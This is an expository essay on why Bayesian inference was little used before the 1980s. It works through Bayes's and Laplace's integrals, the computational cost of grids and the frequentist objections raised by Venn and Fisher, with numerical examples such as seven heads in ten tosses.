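# Why Bayesian inference was little used before the 1980s: computation and the dispute with frequentist statistics

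## What a Bayesian calculation requires and why it becomes hard

Bayesian inference is a statistical method that uses a probability distribution to describe what people know about an unknown quantity, and revises that distribution when data arrive. Its central rule, Bayes' theorem, is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister who died in 1761. Richard Price read Bayes's essay on the subject to the Royal Society in December 1763. Until about 1950 the method was usually called inverse probability, because it works backwards from observed effects to their causes.

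Bayesian inference went out of use and later came back. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, writes that inverse probability was the normal way to draw conclusions from data in the nineteenth century, and that the change to frequentist statistics was largely complete by 1950. Frequentist statistics judges a method by how often it would be right in repeated samples, and gives no probabilities to fixed unknowns. Philip Dawid, in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), recalled that practically every Bayesian in the world attended the first Valencia meeting on Bayesian statistics in 1979, and that there were no more than 50 of them. Numbers grew quickly from the 1990s, and Bayesian methods are now ordinary. Andrew Gelman, in *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* (2025), puts their peak as a share of all statistics at around 2010.

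In all but the simplest problems, Bayes' theorem requires an integral or a sum that nobody could work out before fast computers and good algorithms. Giulio D'Agostini, in *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, counts those integrals among the reasons scientists abandoned Bayesian inference at the beginning of the twentieth century. Green, Łatuszyński and colleagues (2015) write in *Bayesian computation* that a significant role for Bayesian inference in statistical practice was "really on hold" until flexible computational tools appeared.

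The difficulty of the calculations explains the delayed return of Bayesian inference more easily than its abandonment, since the nineteenth-century users of inverse probability had no computers either. Robert (2010), in *Bayesian computational methods*, supposes that an average statistician of the mid-1980s would have complained first about the choice of a prior distribution and second about the impossibility of the calculations.

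### The terms of Bayes' theorem

Write θ for the unknown quantity and x for the data. The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution that the analyst assigns to θ before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of θ. Multiplying the two at every value of θ gives a curve that has the right shape but, in general, the wrong total area, and probabilities must add up to one. The area under the curve is the marginal likelihood, p(x). Dividing by it gives the posterior, the probability distribution of θ after the data. For a quantity that can vary continuously,

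p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ.

For a list of separate hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, a sum takes the place of the integral:

P(Hᵢ | x) = P(x | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(x | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ).

The sum is easy to compute when there are only a few hypotheses. *A 250-Year Argument* (Efron, 2013) describes a physicist who learned from a sonogram that she was expecting twin boys and asked whether they would be identical. Her doctor had said that a third of twin births are identical, so the prior probabilities are 1/3 for identical twins and 2/3 for fraternal twins. Identical twins always share a sex and fraternal twins do so half the time, so the likelihoods are 1 and 1/2. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/3 in both cases. The sum is 2/3, and dividing 1/3 by 2/3 gives a posterior probability of one half that the twins are identical.

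The marginal likelihood is only one of the integrals a Bayesian calculation may require. The posterior is a whole distribution, but people usually want something simpler from it, such as an average, the probability that θ lies in some range, or a prediction. Each of these requires another integral over the posterior. Speagle (2019) writes in *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* that the posterior is rarely useful on its own and becomes useful mainly when one integrates over it.

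### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and let θ be its probability of heads. The likelihood of the observed sequence is θ⁷(1−θ)³. Take a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The area under the product of the prior and the likelihood is exactly 1/1320, and dividing the product by this area gives the posterior, 1320 θ⁷(1−θ)³, which is the Beta(8,4) distribution. Its mean is 8/12, or 0.667. The area to the right of θ = 0.5 is 0.887, which is the posterior probability that the coin favours heads.

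The posterior here can be worked out by hand because the prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of curves and needs no numerical integration. Finding the probability that the parameter lies in a given range still requires evaluating an incomplete beta integral. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022) point out in *Computing Bayes* that Bayes could not evaluate this integral in closed form when the numbers of successes and failures were both large.

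A frequentist test of the same data assumes that the coin is fair, so θ is 0.5. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, 120 contain seven heads, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. These total 176, so the probability that a fair coin would give seven heads or more is 176/1024, or 0.172. This is the one-sided p-value. It is a probability of toss results, and calculating it requires no prior.

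Readers often mistake the p-value of 0.172 for the probability that the coin is fair or that it does not favour heads. The Bayesian probability that it does not favour heads is 1 − 0.887, or 0.113. Robert notes that the Bayesian assessment of a hypothesis integrates over the possible values of the parameter, while a p-value ranges over the possible observations. The p-value here includes the probabilities of eight, nine and ten heads, which did not occur, and uses no value of θ other than 0.5.

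Ranges of values differ in the same way. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would produce an interval containing the true value at least 95% of the time. For the coin, the standard exact method gives 0.35 to 0.93. If θ were at the lower end, the probability of seven or more heads would be 2.5%, and if θ were at the upper end, the probability of seven or fewer would be 2.5%. The central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.39 to 0.89, and a Bayesian may say that θ lies in this range with probability 0.95.

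The choice makes little practical difference for the coin, but it can matter a great deal in other problems. VanderPlas (2014), in *Frequentism and Bayesianism*, takes an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A chemical prevents a device from failing until an unknown time θ, after which random failures begin. Three failures occur at times 10, 12 and 15, so θ cannot be later than 10. A 95% confidence interval built from the sample mean runs from 10.2 to 12.2, and every value in it is impossible. The method is still valid, since simulation confirms that its intervals contain θ 95% of the time, but this sample is among the other 5%. The Bayesian interval, with a flat prior, is 9.0 to 10.0. VanderPlas adds that a frequentist who began from a different estimate would get nearly the same interval as the Bayesian, so the example is evidence against careless use of confidence intervals more than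 against frequentist statistics as a whole.

### Unknowns that nobody asked about

Most real models contain nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that the model needs but the question is not about. VanderPlas illustrates them with a game that goes back to Bayes's essay. Carol rolls a ball along a table that the players cannot see and marks where it stops. She then rolls more balls. Alice scores a point when a ball stops on one side of the mark, and Bob scores when it stops on the other. The first to six points wins. Alice leads five to three, and the problem is to find the probability that Bob wins.

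Bob needs three points in a row to win. The position of the mark is the nuisance parameter, and it determines the probability p that Alice wins each point. A quick method estimates p as 5/8 from the score and gives Bob a (3/8)³ chance, or 0.053. The Bayesian method averages (1−p)³ over every possible p, weighted by its posterior probability, and gives 1/11, or 0.091. A simulation of many games agrees with 1/11. The quick method gives too low an answer because it ignores the uncertainty in p, which is still large given the score, and much of Bob's chance comes from positions of the mark that favour him. VanderPlas says that frequentist corrections exist but take more expertise to find.

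Statisticians call averaging over a nuisance parameter in this way "integrating it out", and this step is where Bayesian calculations become hard. The game has one nuisance parameter, but Efron gives an example with four. It uses the test scores of 22 students in two subjects, described by a bivariate normal distribution with five parameters, and the question concerns one particular combination of those parameters. Under a standard prior, integrating over the other four dimensions gives a 90% probability that this combination lies between 0.68 and 0.89. Efron's frequentist interval, 0.63 to 0.88, is noticeably lower. In a related problem with the same data, where the nuisance parameters drop out of the mathematics, the Bayesian and frequentist intervals agreed to within 0.001.

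### How the work grows

The direct way to compute an integral is quadrature, which means evaluating the function at chosen points and adding up the results with suitable weights. If 20 points are enough to trace a curve in one dimension, two parameters need a grid of 20 × 20, or 400 points. A clerk who took a minute over each evaluation would finish in under seven hours. Three parameters need 8,000 points, which would take the clerk more than three 40-hour weeks. Ten parameters need 20¹⁰ points, about 10¹³, which would take some 118 days on a machine that made a million evaluations a second.

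Unknowns that take only two values lead to the same growth. If a doctor considers 20 diseases, each of which a patient may or may not have, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and the marginal likelihood of a set of symptoms is a sum over all of them. In general, n yes/no variables have 2ⁿ joint states. If the doctor could assume that the patient has exactly one disease, the sum would have only 20 terms, so the amount of computation depends on the model's assumptions as well as the number of unknowns. Robert points to a similar count in ordinary regression, which fits an outcome to several explanatory variables. With p candidate variables there are 2ᵖ possible submodels, and each may need its own integral.

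The times below assume a million evaluations a second.

| Unknowns | Grid points, 20 per unknown | Time | Joint states of yes/no unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | under a millisecond | 4 | under a millisecond |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3 seconds | 32 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 118 days | 1,024 | a millisecond |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹² years | about 1 million | 1 second |
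| 50 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁵ | 4 × 10⁵¹ years | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |

Faster machines only slightly increase the number of parameters a grid can handle. Wolfson (2026), in *SunBURST*, assumes a billion evaluations a second and a coarser grid of ten points per parameter. A model with ten parameters then takes ten seconds, and one with twenty takes about 3,000 years. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth in computation the curse of dimensionality.

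Nearly all of the evaluations on such a grid are wasted, which makes the calculation hard but also suggests a way round the difficulty. Data usually confine each parameter to a small part of the range allowed by the prior. If the prior is ten times as wide as the posterior in every direction, then with ten parameters the posterior fills one part in 10¹⁰ of the space. With 20 grid points per parameter, only about two in each direction fall inside the posterior, so roughly a thousand of the 10¹³ evaluations matter, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Points scattered at random over the same space would fall inside it just as rarely.

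The table therefore shows how much computation brute force needs, and a problem with helpful structure can need far less. Wolfson uses a form of the Laplace approximation, which replaces a posterior with a normal curve centred on its peak, to compute the marginal likelihood for a 1,024-parameter problem in under seven seconds on a consumer graphics processor. The test posterior was normal, so the approximation was exact. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the family of methods that changed Bayesian practice after 1990. It draws dependent random samples whose long-run distribution is the posterior, so most of its computation goes to the regions that hold most of the probability.

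### Why maximising a likelihood is cheaper

The most common frequentist estimate, maximum likelihood, is the value of θ at which the likelihood is highest. For the coin, setting the slope of the log-likelihood, 7 log θ + 3 log(1−θ), to zero gives 7/θ = 3/(1−θ), so θ = 0.7. The area under the curve is not needed, because dividing a curve by a constant does not move its peak.

With many parameters, a computer or a person working by hand can look for the maximum of the likelihood by starting at some point and repeatedly moving uphill. Each step requires the slope for every parameter, so ten parameters need ten slopes per step, whereas the grid needed 10¹³ evaluations. Fitting a straight line to data needs no search, because linear algebra gives the answer in one formula. The sharpness of the peak also gives an approximate measure of error, which for the coin is 0.145 on either side of 0.7. Maximisation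 has its own problems, chiefly likelihoods with several peaks, but these do not in general grow with the number of parameters as the grid does.

Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman built most of frequentist theory between the 1910s and the 1930s. Efron considers their procedures "an almost perfect fit" to the scientific needs and computational limits of the century, but he does not say here how much of that fit was computational.

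A Bayesian can also save labour by maximising, but doing only that gives up most of what the method offers. With a uniform prior, the posterior peaks at the same 0.7, but the peak alone gives neither the 0.887 nor the corrected odds in Alice and Bob's game. In many dimensions, the peak is also a poor guide to where the probability lies. For 100 independent unknowns, each with a standard normal posterior, Wolfson shows that almost all the probability is in a thin shell about ten standard deviations from the peak.

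### Objections that a computer does not remove

Two other objections to Bayesian inference are unrelated to how much calculation is needed, and both apply fully even to the coin example, which requires little calculation.

A Bayesian calculation requires a prior. In the twins problem the doctor took it from birth records, but most new questions have no such record. Efron considers the use of Bayes' theorem without genuine prior experience the centre of the whole controversy. Even a uniform prior, which looks like a neutral way to express ignorance, depends on the scale one chooses. Someone who knows nothing about θ, a coin's probability of heads, presumably knows nothing about √θ either. Yet before any toss, a uniform prior on θ gives a probability of 0.5 that the coin favours heads, while a uniform prior on √θ gives 0.293. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior means of θ are 0.667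 and 0.652. More tosses would close this small gap but would not settle which prior was right. The usual Bayesian reply, which VanderPlas reports, is that frequentist results often match a Bayesian analysis under some unstated prior, and that it is better to state it. Frequentists answer that a subjective choice that biases the result has no place in scientific analysis.

The other objection concerns the meaning of probability. A strict frequentist defines a probability as the frequency of a result in an unlimited series of repetitions. The coin's θ has a single value that stays the same in every repetition, so on that definition it is meaningless to say that θ exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.887, whatever the prior. For a Bayesian, the figure measures a degree of certainty, which can apply to a fixed unknown as well as a varying one. Both sides accept Bayes' theorem, which follows from the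 ordinary rules of probability, but they disagree about whether it can be applied to θ.

These objections suggest a rough way to tell from the historical record whether computation kept a statistician from using Bayesian methods. The integral in the coin problem is easy, so a statistician who rejected the Bayesian answer even there must have had another reason. If a statistician accepted that answer but turned to other methods once a model had ten parameters, the difficulty of the integral may well have been the reason.

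The test is only rough, because the difficulty of the integral also affected the choice of prior. Robert gives the example of a single normal observation with an unknown mean. A normal prior gives a one-line formula for the posterior mean, but a prior built from several heavier-tailed curves leads to integrals with no closed form, even though the mean is still the only unknown. An analyst without a computer therefore had good reason to choose a prior that kept the algebra manageable, and a critic could fairly ask whether that prior described anyone's knowledge.

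## Bayesian calculation by hand, 1763–1920

Scientists relied on inverse probability most heavily when they had only pen, paper and tables of logarithms. They could do the calculations by hand because most of their problems had a single unknown, and because the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a short formula in 1774 that approximated the difficult integral.

### Bayes's integral

Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, set himself one problem. An event has happened p times and failed q times in n = p + q trials, and the observer knows nothing else about it. What is the probability that θ, its chance of happening in a single trial, lies between two values a and b? Bayes worked with areas under a curve. In modern notation his answer is

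P(a < θ < b | data) = ∫ₐᵇ θ^p (1−θ)^q dθ / ∫₀¹ θ^p (1−θ)^q dθ.

The lower integral is easy to calculate. Bayes showed that it equals 1/((n+1)E), where E is the number of possible orders of p successes and q failures. For seven heads and three tails, E is 120, so the integral is 1/1320, as in the coin example.

The upper integral covers only part of the curve, and mathematicians now call it the incomplete beta function. Bayes calculated it exactly by multiplying out (1−θ)^q into a sum of powers of θ and integrating each power. With seven heads and three tails, the area to the left of θ is θ⁸/8 − 3θ⁹/9 + 3θ¹⁰/10 − θ¹¹/11. At θ = 0.5 this is 0.0000858, and multiplying by 1320 gives 0.113, the probability that the coin does not favour heads. The sum has q + 1 terms. If successes are the rarer outcome, p and q can be exchanged, so the method becomes unmanageable only when both numbers are large.

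Bayes also had to justify the uniform prior. In his physical model a ball thrown onto a level table fixes θ, so the prior follows from the way the table is made. For events in general he argued from the number of successes. Someone who knows nothing about an event has no reason to expect one number of successes in n trials more than another, and a uniform prior on θ gives each of the n + 1 possible numbers the same probability. The argument requires the prior to be uniform on θ itself, because a uniform prior on √θ would give a single toss only one chance in three of landing heads. According to Richard Price's letter submitting the essay to the Royal Society, Bayes first assumed the uniform prior, then feared that it "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable". He moved the argument for it out of the proofs and into a separate note.

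### Price's examples and Bayes's bounds

*Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler 2018) credits Bayes with the theory and Price with about half of the published paper, including every numerical example. Some of the examples needed almost no computation, because if an event has happened p times and never failed, q is 0 and the probability that θ is below a is a^(p+1). Price imagined someone who had seen the sun return a million times, and found a probability of 0.535 that the odds on another return were no better than 1,600,000 to 1. In 1767 he applied the same numbers to the tides to argue against David Hume's claim that long experience rules out miracles.

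Price's lottery examples were harder to calculate. A man who knows nothing about a lottery hears some blanks and prizes drawn, and guesses that the wheel holds between 9 and 11 blanks for every prize. For up to 100 blanks and 10 prizes, Price could use the exact series to find the probability that the guess was right. For 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes, the series has 101 terms at each end of the interval, and he wrote that it would take "immense labour". The terms also alternate in sign and almost cancel. The largest is more than 10¹²⁵ times the size of the answer, so a clerk would have to work out each one to well over a hundred significant figures. Bayes had an equivalent series with no negative terms, but it also has 101 terms.

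For such cases Bayes calculated an upper and a lower bound. The curve θ^p(1−θ)^q is lopsided unless p and q are equal, so Bayes replaced it with a symmetrical curve that has the same peak, at p/n. At a distance z from the peak, the height of this curve is the peak height times (1 − n²z²/pq)^(n/2). At every distance z, the symmetrical curve is higher than the true curve on one side of the peak and lower than it on the other. Its area from the peak out to z therefore lies between the true curve's areas on the two sides, and near the peak a few terms of a series are enough to compute it. Bayes then bounded the difference between the two true areas, which gave him bounds on their sum. Price published the proof in 1764, mostly in Bayes's words, as *A Demonstration of the Second Rule in the Essay*.

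The bounds were wide, lying 8 or 9% on either side of the estimate for 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes. Price's published bounds were 0.795 and 0.941, which do not contain the correct probability, 0.705, because the rule as first printed lacked a factor of two. The 1764 paper includes the factor, which changes the bounds to 0.651 and 0.770. Price still thought the bounds too far apart, and wrote of a closer approximation, "this I must leave abler persons to seek".

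Martin and colleagues report Stigler's conjecture that the poor approximation may explain why Bayes never published, and perhaps why the essay attracted so little attention. Bayes seems to have had his result by 1749, when he apparently described it to the philosopher David Hartley, but he died in 1761 without publishing it. Price's covering letter gives the conjecture some support, because Price admits there that the approximate rules fell short of their purpose. But the letter, the only document that describes Bayes's thinking, also records his worry about the prior, which is another possible explanation.

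### Laplace's approximation

Laplace developed inverse probability independently, apparently without having seen Bayes's essay. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls this memoir the first widely read presentation of the method. Laplace considered tickets drawn from an urn with an unknown proportion of white ones, which leads to the same integral. His solution uses the fact that nearly all of the area lies close to the peak when n is large. In modern notation, the solution is as follows.

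Take the logarithm of the curve, which turns a product of high powers into a sum:

L(θ) = p log θ + q log(1−θ).

Its slope, p/θ − q/(1−θ), is zero at the peak, θ̂ = p/n. Now expand L around the peak. The first-order term vanishes because the slope there is zero, so the leading correction comes from the second derivative, −p/θ² − q/(1−θ)², which at the peak equals −n³/pq. Writing σ² for pq/n³ and dropping all higher terms gives

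L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − (θ−θ̂)²/2σ².

Undoing the logarithm gives a normal curve:

θ^p (1−θ)^q ≈ θ̂^p (1−θ̂)^q e^(−(θ−θ̂)²/2σ²).

The area under e^(−(θ−θ̂)²/2σ²) is σ√(2π). The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the height of the peak times σ√(2π). When one divides by it, the height cancels, and the posterior is approximately a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and standard deviation σ. If Φ(t) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of t, then

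P(a < θ < b | data) ≈ Φ((b−θ̂)/σ) − Φ((a−θ̂)/σ).

One table of Φ is enough for every value of p and q. Bayes had come close to this result, since his symmetrical curve approaches Laplace's normal curve as n grows.

For seven heads in ten tosses, θ̂ is 0.7 and σ is √0.021, or 0.145. The value 0.5 is 1.38 standard deviations below the peak, so the approximate probability that the coin favours heads is Φ(1.38), or 0.916. The exact value is 0.887. The true posterior has a longer tail on the left than on the right, whereas the normal curve is symmetric and puts about 2% of its area above 1, the largest possible value of θ.

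The approximation's error shrinks as data accumulate. With 14 heads in 20 tosses, it gives a probability of 0.975 that the coin favours heads, and the exact answer is 0.961. With 28 heads in 40, the figures are 0.997 and 0.994. If a limit stays the same number of standard deviations from the peak, four times as much data roughly halves the error. The approximation is less reliable for small probabilities far from the peak. In the 40-toss example, it gives a probability of 0.0029 that the coin does not favour heads, half the correct figure of 0.0058.

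The approximation is very good near the peak, as Price's lottery examples show. The interval is 9 to 11 blanks per prize in every row except the last, where it is very nearly that.

| Blanks drawn | Prizes drawn | Price's answer | Correct value | Laplace's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
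| 100 | 10 | 0.251 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.795 to 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.706 |

Price made a slip in the fourth row, where the exact series has eleven terms. Laplace's formula gives the correct answer for the same case using two entries from a table. After 1774, a single unknown proportion was no longer a serious computational problem, since Bayes's series worked for small counts and Laplace's formula for large ones. The formula works for most smooth likelihoods, and statisticians revived it in 1986 for models with several parameters.

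### Boys and girls in Paris

In *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781), Laplace used the method on a question that people took seriously at the time, whether nature favours the birth of boys. His data were the Paris births from 1745 to 1770, 251,527 boys and 241,945 girls. He put a uniform prior on θ, the probability that a child is a boy, and asked how probable it was that θ is one half or less.

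The value one half lies more than 13 standard deviations below the peak. At that distance Laplace integrated by parts repeatedly, starting at the boundary, instead of using the normal curve. This gave a series in which each term is much smaller than the one before. The first term alone is slightly too large and the first two together are slightly too small, so he could bound his error. He ignored the second term, which was about 1/200 of the first. He carried his logarithms to twelve decimals because he had to multiply them by numbers around 250,000. An error of half a unit in the seventh decimal would have changed the answer by about 3%.

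The result was about 1.15 × 10⁻⁴². Laplace considered it as certain as any other moral truth that a birth was more likely to be a boy than a girl. He also found a probability of a little less than 1 in 259 that boys would not outnumber girls among 20,000 Paris births in a given year. For that he had to average over the possible values of θ, as in Alice and Bob's game.

With so much data the prior hardly matters. Suppose a sceptic starts with a probability of one half that boys and girls are exactly equally likely, and spreads the other half evenly over all values of θ. Given the Paris figures, the sceptic's probability of exact equality falls to about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. Large counts thus made disputes about the prior unimportant in practice, and they also made Laplace's approximation accurate.

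### Edgeworth, Gosset and Pearson

Some problems with two unknowns were also within reach. Fienberg credits the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth with one of the earliest derivations of what is now Student's t-distribution, and notes that Lüroth had obtained it by inverse probability in 1876. Take n measurements from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are both unknown. The question concerns μ, so σ is a nuisance parameter. Edgeworth gave uniform priors to μ and to h = 1/σ. If x̄ is the average of the measurements and S is the sum of their squared distances from it, the posterior is proportional to

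h^n exp(−h²[S + n(μ−x̄)²]/2).

With a uniform prior on h, the integral over h has a closed form and leaves a curve for μ proportional to [S + n(μ−x̄)²]^(−(n+1)/2). This is a t-distribution, which looks like a normal curve with heavier tails. It has n degrees of freedom, the number that sets how heavy the tails are. A prior proportional to 1/h gives the n − 1 degrees of freedom found in modern textbooks, and the difference is noticeable for a small sample.

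William Gosset, who worked at the Guinness brewery in Dublin and published as "Student", arrived at the t-distribution in 1908. Historians disagree about whether he used inverse probability. The mathematics cannot settle the question, because the same curve describes both how averages vary over repeated samples and, with the 1/h prior, the posterior for μ. Fienberg finds the Bayesian reasoning reasonably clear in Gosset's other 1908 paper, on the correlation coefficient, but a reviewer of Fienberg's article thought Gosset was unclear about these matters. Fienberg replies that no comprehensive alternative to inverse probability existed in 1908, which makes his reading likely but does not prove it.

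Gosset did this work in the London laboratory of Karl Pearson, then a leading figure in English statistics. Pearson accepted Laplace's form of inverse probability but argued that past experience should help determine the prior. Fienberg quotes the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys as saying of inverse probability that Pearson "seldom used it in actual applications".

Pearson's laboratory eventually produced the tables that Bayes and Price had lacked. *Tables of the Incomplete Beta-Function*, which Pearson edited, came out in 1934. It gives the integral to seven decimal places, with both parameters running up to 50 and θ rising in steps of 0.01. That makes almost 190,000 combinations, and Pearson's staff had only hand-operated calculating machines. A lottery with 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes still requires parameters far larger than those in the tables.

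Pearson had his own uses for this function. The beta curve belongs to the family of curves that he used to describe skewed data, and the same integral gives the tail of a binomial distribution. The posterior probability of 0.113 that the coin does not favour heads is exactly the probability that a fair coin gives eight or more heads in eleven tosses. The frequentist p-value of 0.172 is also a value of the incomplete beta function, with slightly different parameters. Both schools needed the same table for this problem, so the labour of calculation was no reason to prefer the frequentist test.

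### The nineteenth-century critics

Philosophers and mathematicians in this period raised objections that had little to do with the labour of calculation. According to Fienberg, who draws on the historian Lorraine Daston, at least six authors between 1837 and 1843 distinguished the probabilities of things from the probabilities of people's beliefs about things. One of them, Antoine Augustin Cournot, sharply criticised the way Condorcet and Laplace assigned probabilities to causes. George Boole, John Venn and the Edinburgh mathematician George Chrystal later argued that the inverse method was incompatible with objective probabilities. Strict frequentists object to giving the coin's θ a probability for the same reason that these critics objected to giving causes probabilities.

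They also attacked the uniform prior. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each black or white, and someone draws nine of them, all white. If every possible number of white balls was equally probable at the start, the last ball is white with probability 10/11. If every possible arrangement of colours was equally probable, the last ball is white with probability 1/2, and the observer has learned nothing about it from the nine draws. Either assumption could be said to represent complete ignorance. Bayes's argument from the number of successes leads to the first, but it does not explain why an ignorant person should treat numbers of successes, rather than arrangements, as equally probable.

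Venn doubted that the problem was always well defined. The economist William Stanley Jevons had written that after one sighting of a shark with a pilot fish beside it, the odds were 2 to 1 that the next shark would have one too. Venn, as Stigler relates, asked which features of that sighting had to recur, such as whether the fish had to swim ahead, at the same distance, in the same ocean and season. Price had dealt with part of this difficulty more than a century earlier by leaving out the first observation. He held that nobody could have a prior for an event before seeing that it was possible, so his count of sunrises began with the second.

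The urn problem needs one line of arithmetic and Jevons's shark needs less, so the critics were rejecting answers that anyone could compute.

According to Fienberg, critics such as Venn did not displace inverse probability because nobody offered a frequentist system that people could apply. The German scientist Gustav Fechner studied frequency distributions, for example, but his account was vague and general. An astronomer or actuary who accepted all of Venn's criticisms would still have had no other procedure for interpreting data. Ronald Fisher learned inverse probability when he began studying statistics at Cambridge in 1909, and over the following decade he worked out a replacement for it.

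## Fisher, Neyman and Pearson replace inverse probability, 1920–1945

Between 1912 and 1937 Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a full set of procedures for drawing conclusions from data without a prior, which the nineteenth-century critics of inverse probability had never offered. Fisher wanted such procedures because he thought uniform priors were arbitrary and saw no meaning in the probability of a fixed unknown. He hardly mentioned the difficulty of Bayesian integrals as a reason. Ease of calculation mattered more to the spread of the new methods, which a biologist could apply with a desk calculator and a printed table.

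### From inverse probability to likelihood

Fisher published his first statistical paper in 1912, while still an undergraduate (reprinted in full in Edwards 1997, *Three Early Papers on Efficient Parametric Estimation*). In it he proposed choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, the method he later named maximum likelihood. He called the result "the most probable set of values", which is the language of inverse probability, but he refused to treat the curve he was maximising as a probability distribution.

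For example, suppose that five measurements average 10, that their squared distances from the average add up to 16, and that the measurements follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Maximising the likelihood over both unknowns together gives σ² = 16/5, or 3.2. T. L. Bennett of the Egyptian Survey Department had instead integrated over μ before maximising, as a Bayesian would, and his method gives 16/4, or 4. The integral has a closed form and takes one line. Fisher worked through it and rejected it, calling the integration "illegitimate". He held that the height of the likelihood curve could be used to compare one point with another, but that the area under it changed with the scale used to measure the unknown.

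Fisher took another decade to separate his method from inverse probability. According to Fienberg, a 1916 manuscript still did not distinguish likelihood from inverse probability with a flat prior. Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, writes that Fisher first discussed Bayes in print in 1921, to clear himself of the charge that he had assumed such a prior. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, admitted basing his original argument on inverse probability and withdrew that argument.

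In the 1922 paper Fisher distinguished likelihood from probability. One value of θ may have three times the likelihood of another, but the sum of their likelihoods has no meaning. Fisher later compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant. A Bayesian uses a prior to turn likelihoods into probabilities. Fisher would not, because he defined probability as a ratio of frequencies in an infinite population, and he knew of no population of θs from which the one in question had come.

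### What happens to ignorance when the scale changes

Fisher's main argument against the uniform prior used Bayes's own problem. Let θ be a coin's probability of heads, and define an angle φ by sin φ = 2θ − 1. As θ runs from 0 to 1, φ runs from −90° to 90°. The angle describes the coin just as well as θ does, and Fisher thought it the more suitable scale for some purposes. Someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about φ, so a uniform prior on φ is just as justified as one on θ.

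To compare the two priors, convert a small step in φ into a step in θ. Differentiating the definition gives cos φ dφ = 2 dθ, and cos φ equals 2√(θ(1−θ)), so

dφ = dθ / √(θ(1−θ)).

A prior that is flat in φ is therefore not flat in θ. It piles up near 0 and 1. Before any toss, the uniform prior on θ gives a probability of 0.20 that the coin is biased beyond 0.1 or 0.9, and the uniform prior on φ gives 0.41. After x heads and y tails the posteriors are proportional to

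θ^x (1−θ)^y and θ^(x−½) (1−θ)^(y−½).

With seven heads in ten tosses, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.887 with a uniform prior on θ and 0.898 with a uniform prior on φ, a small difference. The gap widens when one outcome is rare. If a machine has made ten items with no defects, the probability that the next item is defective is 1/12 with a uniform prior on θ and 1/22 with a uniform prior on φ. Two people who both claim complete ignorance thus differ by almost a factor of two. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate on either scale, since seven heads in ten give θ = 0.7 or, equivalently, sin φ = 0.4.

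Fisher made a similar complaint about lists of separate hypotheses. If X and Y are the only possible causes and we don't know which is more likely, each gets a probability of one half. But someone could split X into two versions that would produce the observed result equally often. The three causes then get a third each, and X becomes twice as probable as Y without any new evidence.

Bayes's argument may answer Fisher's objection, because it starts from the number of successes and so fixes the scale on which the prior is uniform. Aldrich reports that the historians A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler both think the argument protects Bayes's prior from this objection, and that Fisher never described it to his readers. But the defence works only for proportions. Most scientists had measurements, whose mean and standard deviation have no matching count of successes.

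### A general theory and a map of eight genes

The 1922 paper also gave statisticians criteria for choosing between estimates, none of which required a prior. A good estimate should approach the true value as data accumulate, vary as little as possible from sample to sample, and where possible use all the relevant information in the data. Fisher could now measure how much information existing methods wasted. Karl Pearson's school fitted curves by matching averages of powers of the data. Fisher found that, for one parameter of one type of Pearson's skewed curves, this method used over 80% of the available information when the curve was close to normal, but 27% or less for the strongly skewed curves he tabulated. Stigler, in *Fisher in 1921*, calls the paper arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics in the twentieth century, and argues that it owed an unacknowledged debt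 to a challenge that Karl Pearson had put to Fisher in 1916.

Fisher first applied maximum likelihood under that name in another paper of 1922. He used it to estimate the seven distances between neighbouring genes in a set of eight, whose order along a fruit-fly chromosome was already given. Breeding experiments had supplied fifteen inconsistent measurements of distances between pairs of these genes. Fisher replaced the exact equations with seven linear ones, and he described calculating their coefficients on a calculating machine as "rapid and mechanical" work.

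Computing the exact posterior for those seven distances on a grid of 20 values each would have taken 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, evaluations. At one a minute, a clerk working 40 hours a week would have needed some 10,000 years. No Bayesian of the time would have attempted this or needed to, because with uniform priors Laplace's approximation centres the posterior on the peak of the likelihood, and finding that peak means solving the same seven equations. With uniform priors and plentiful data, inverse probability and maximum likelihood therefore took the same amount of work. The approximation is rough where the counts are small, and one of Fisher's pairs rested on two crossovers among 48 flies, but his own equations had the same weakness.

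### The handbook and the fiducial argument

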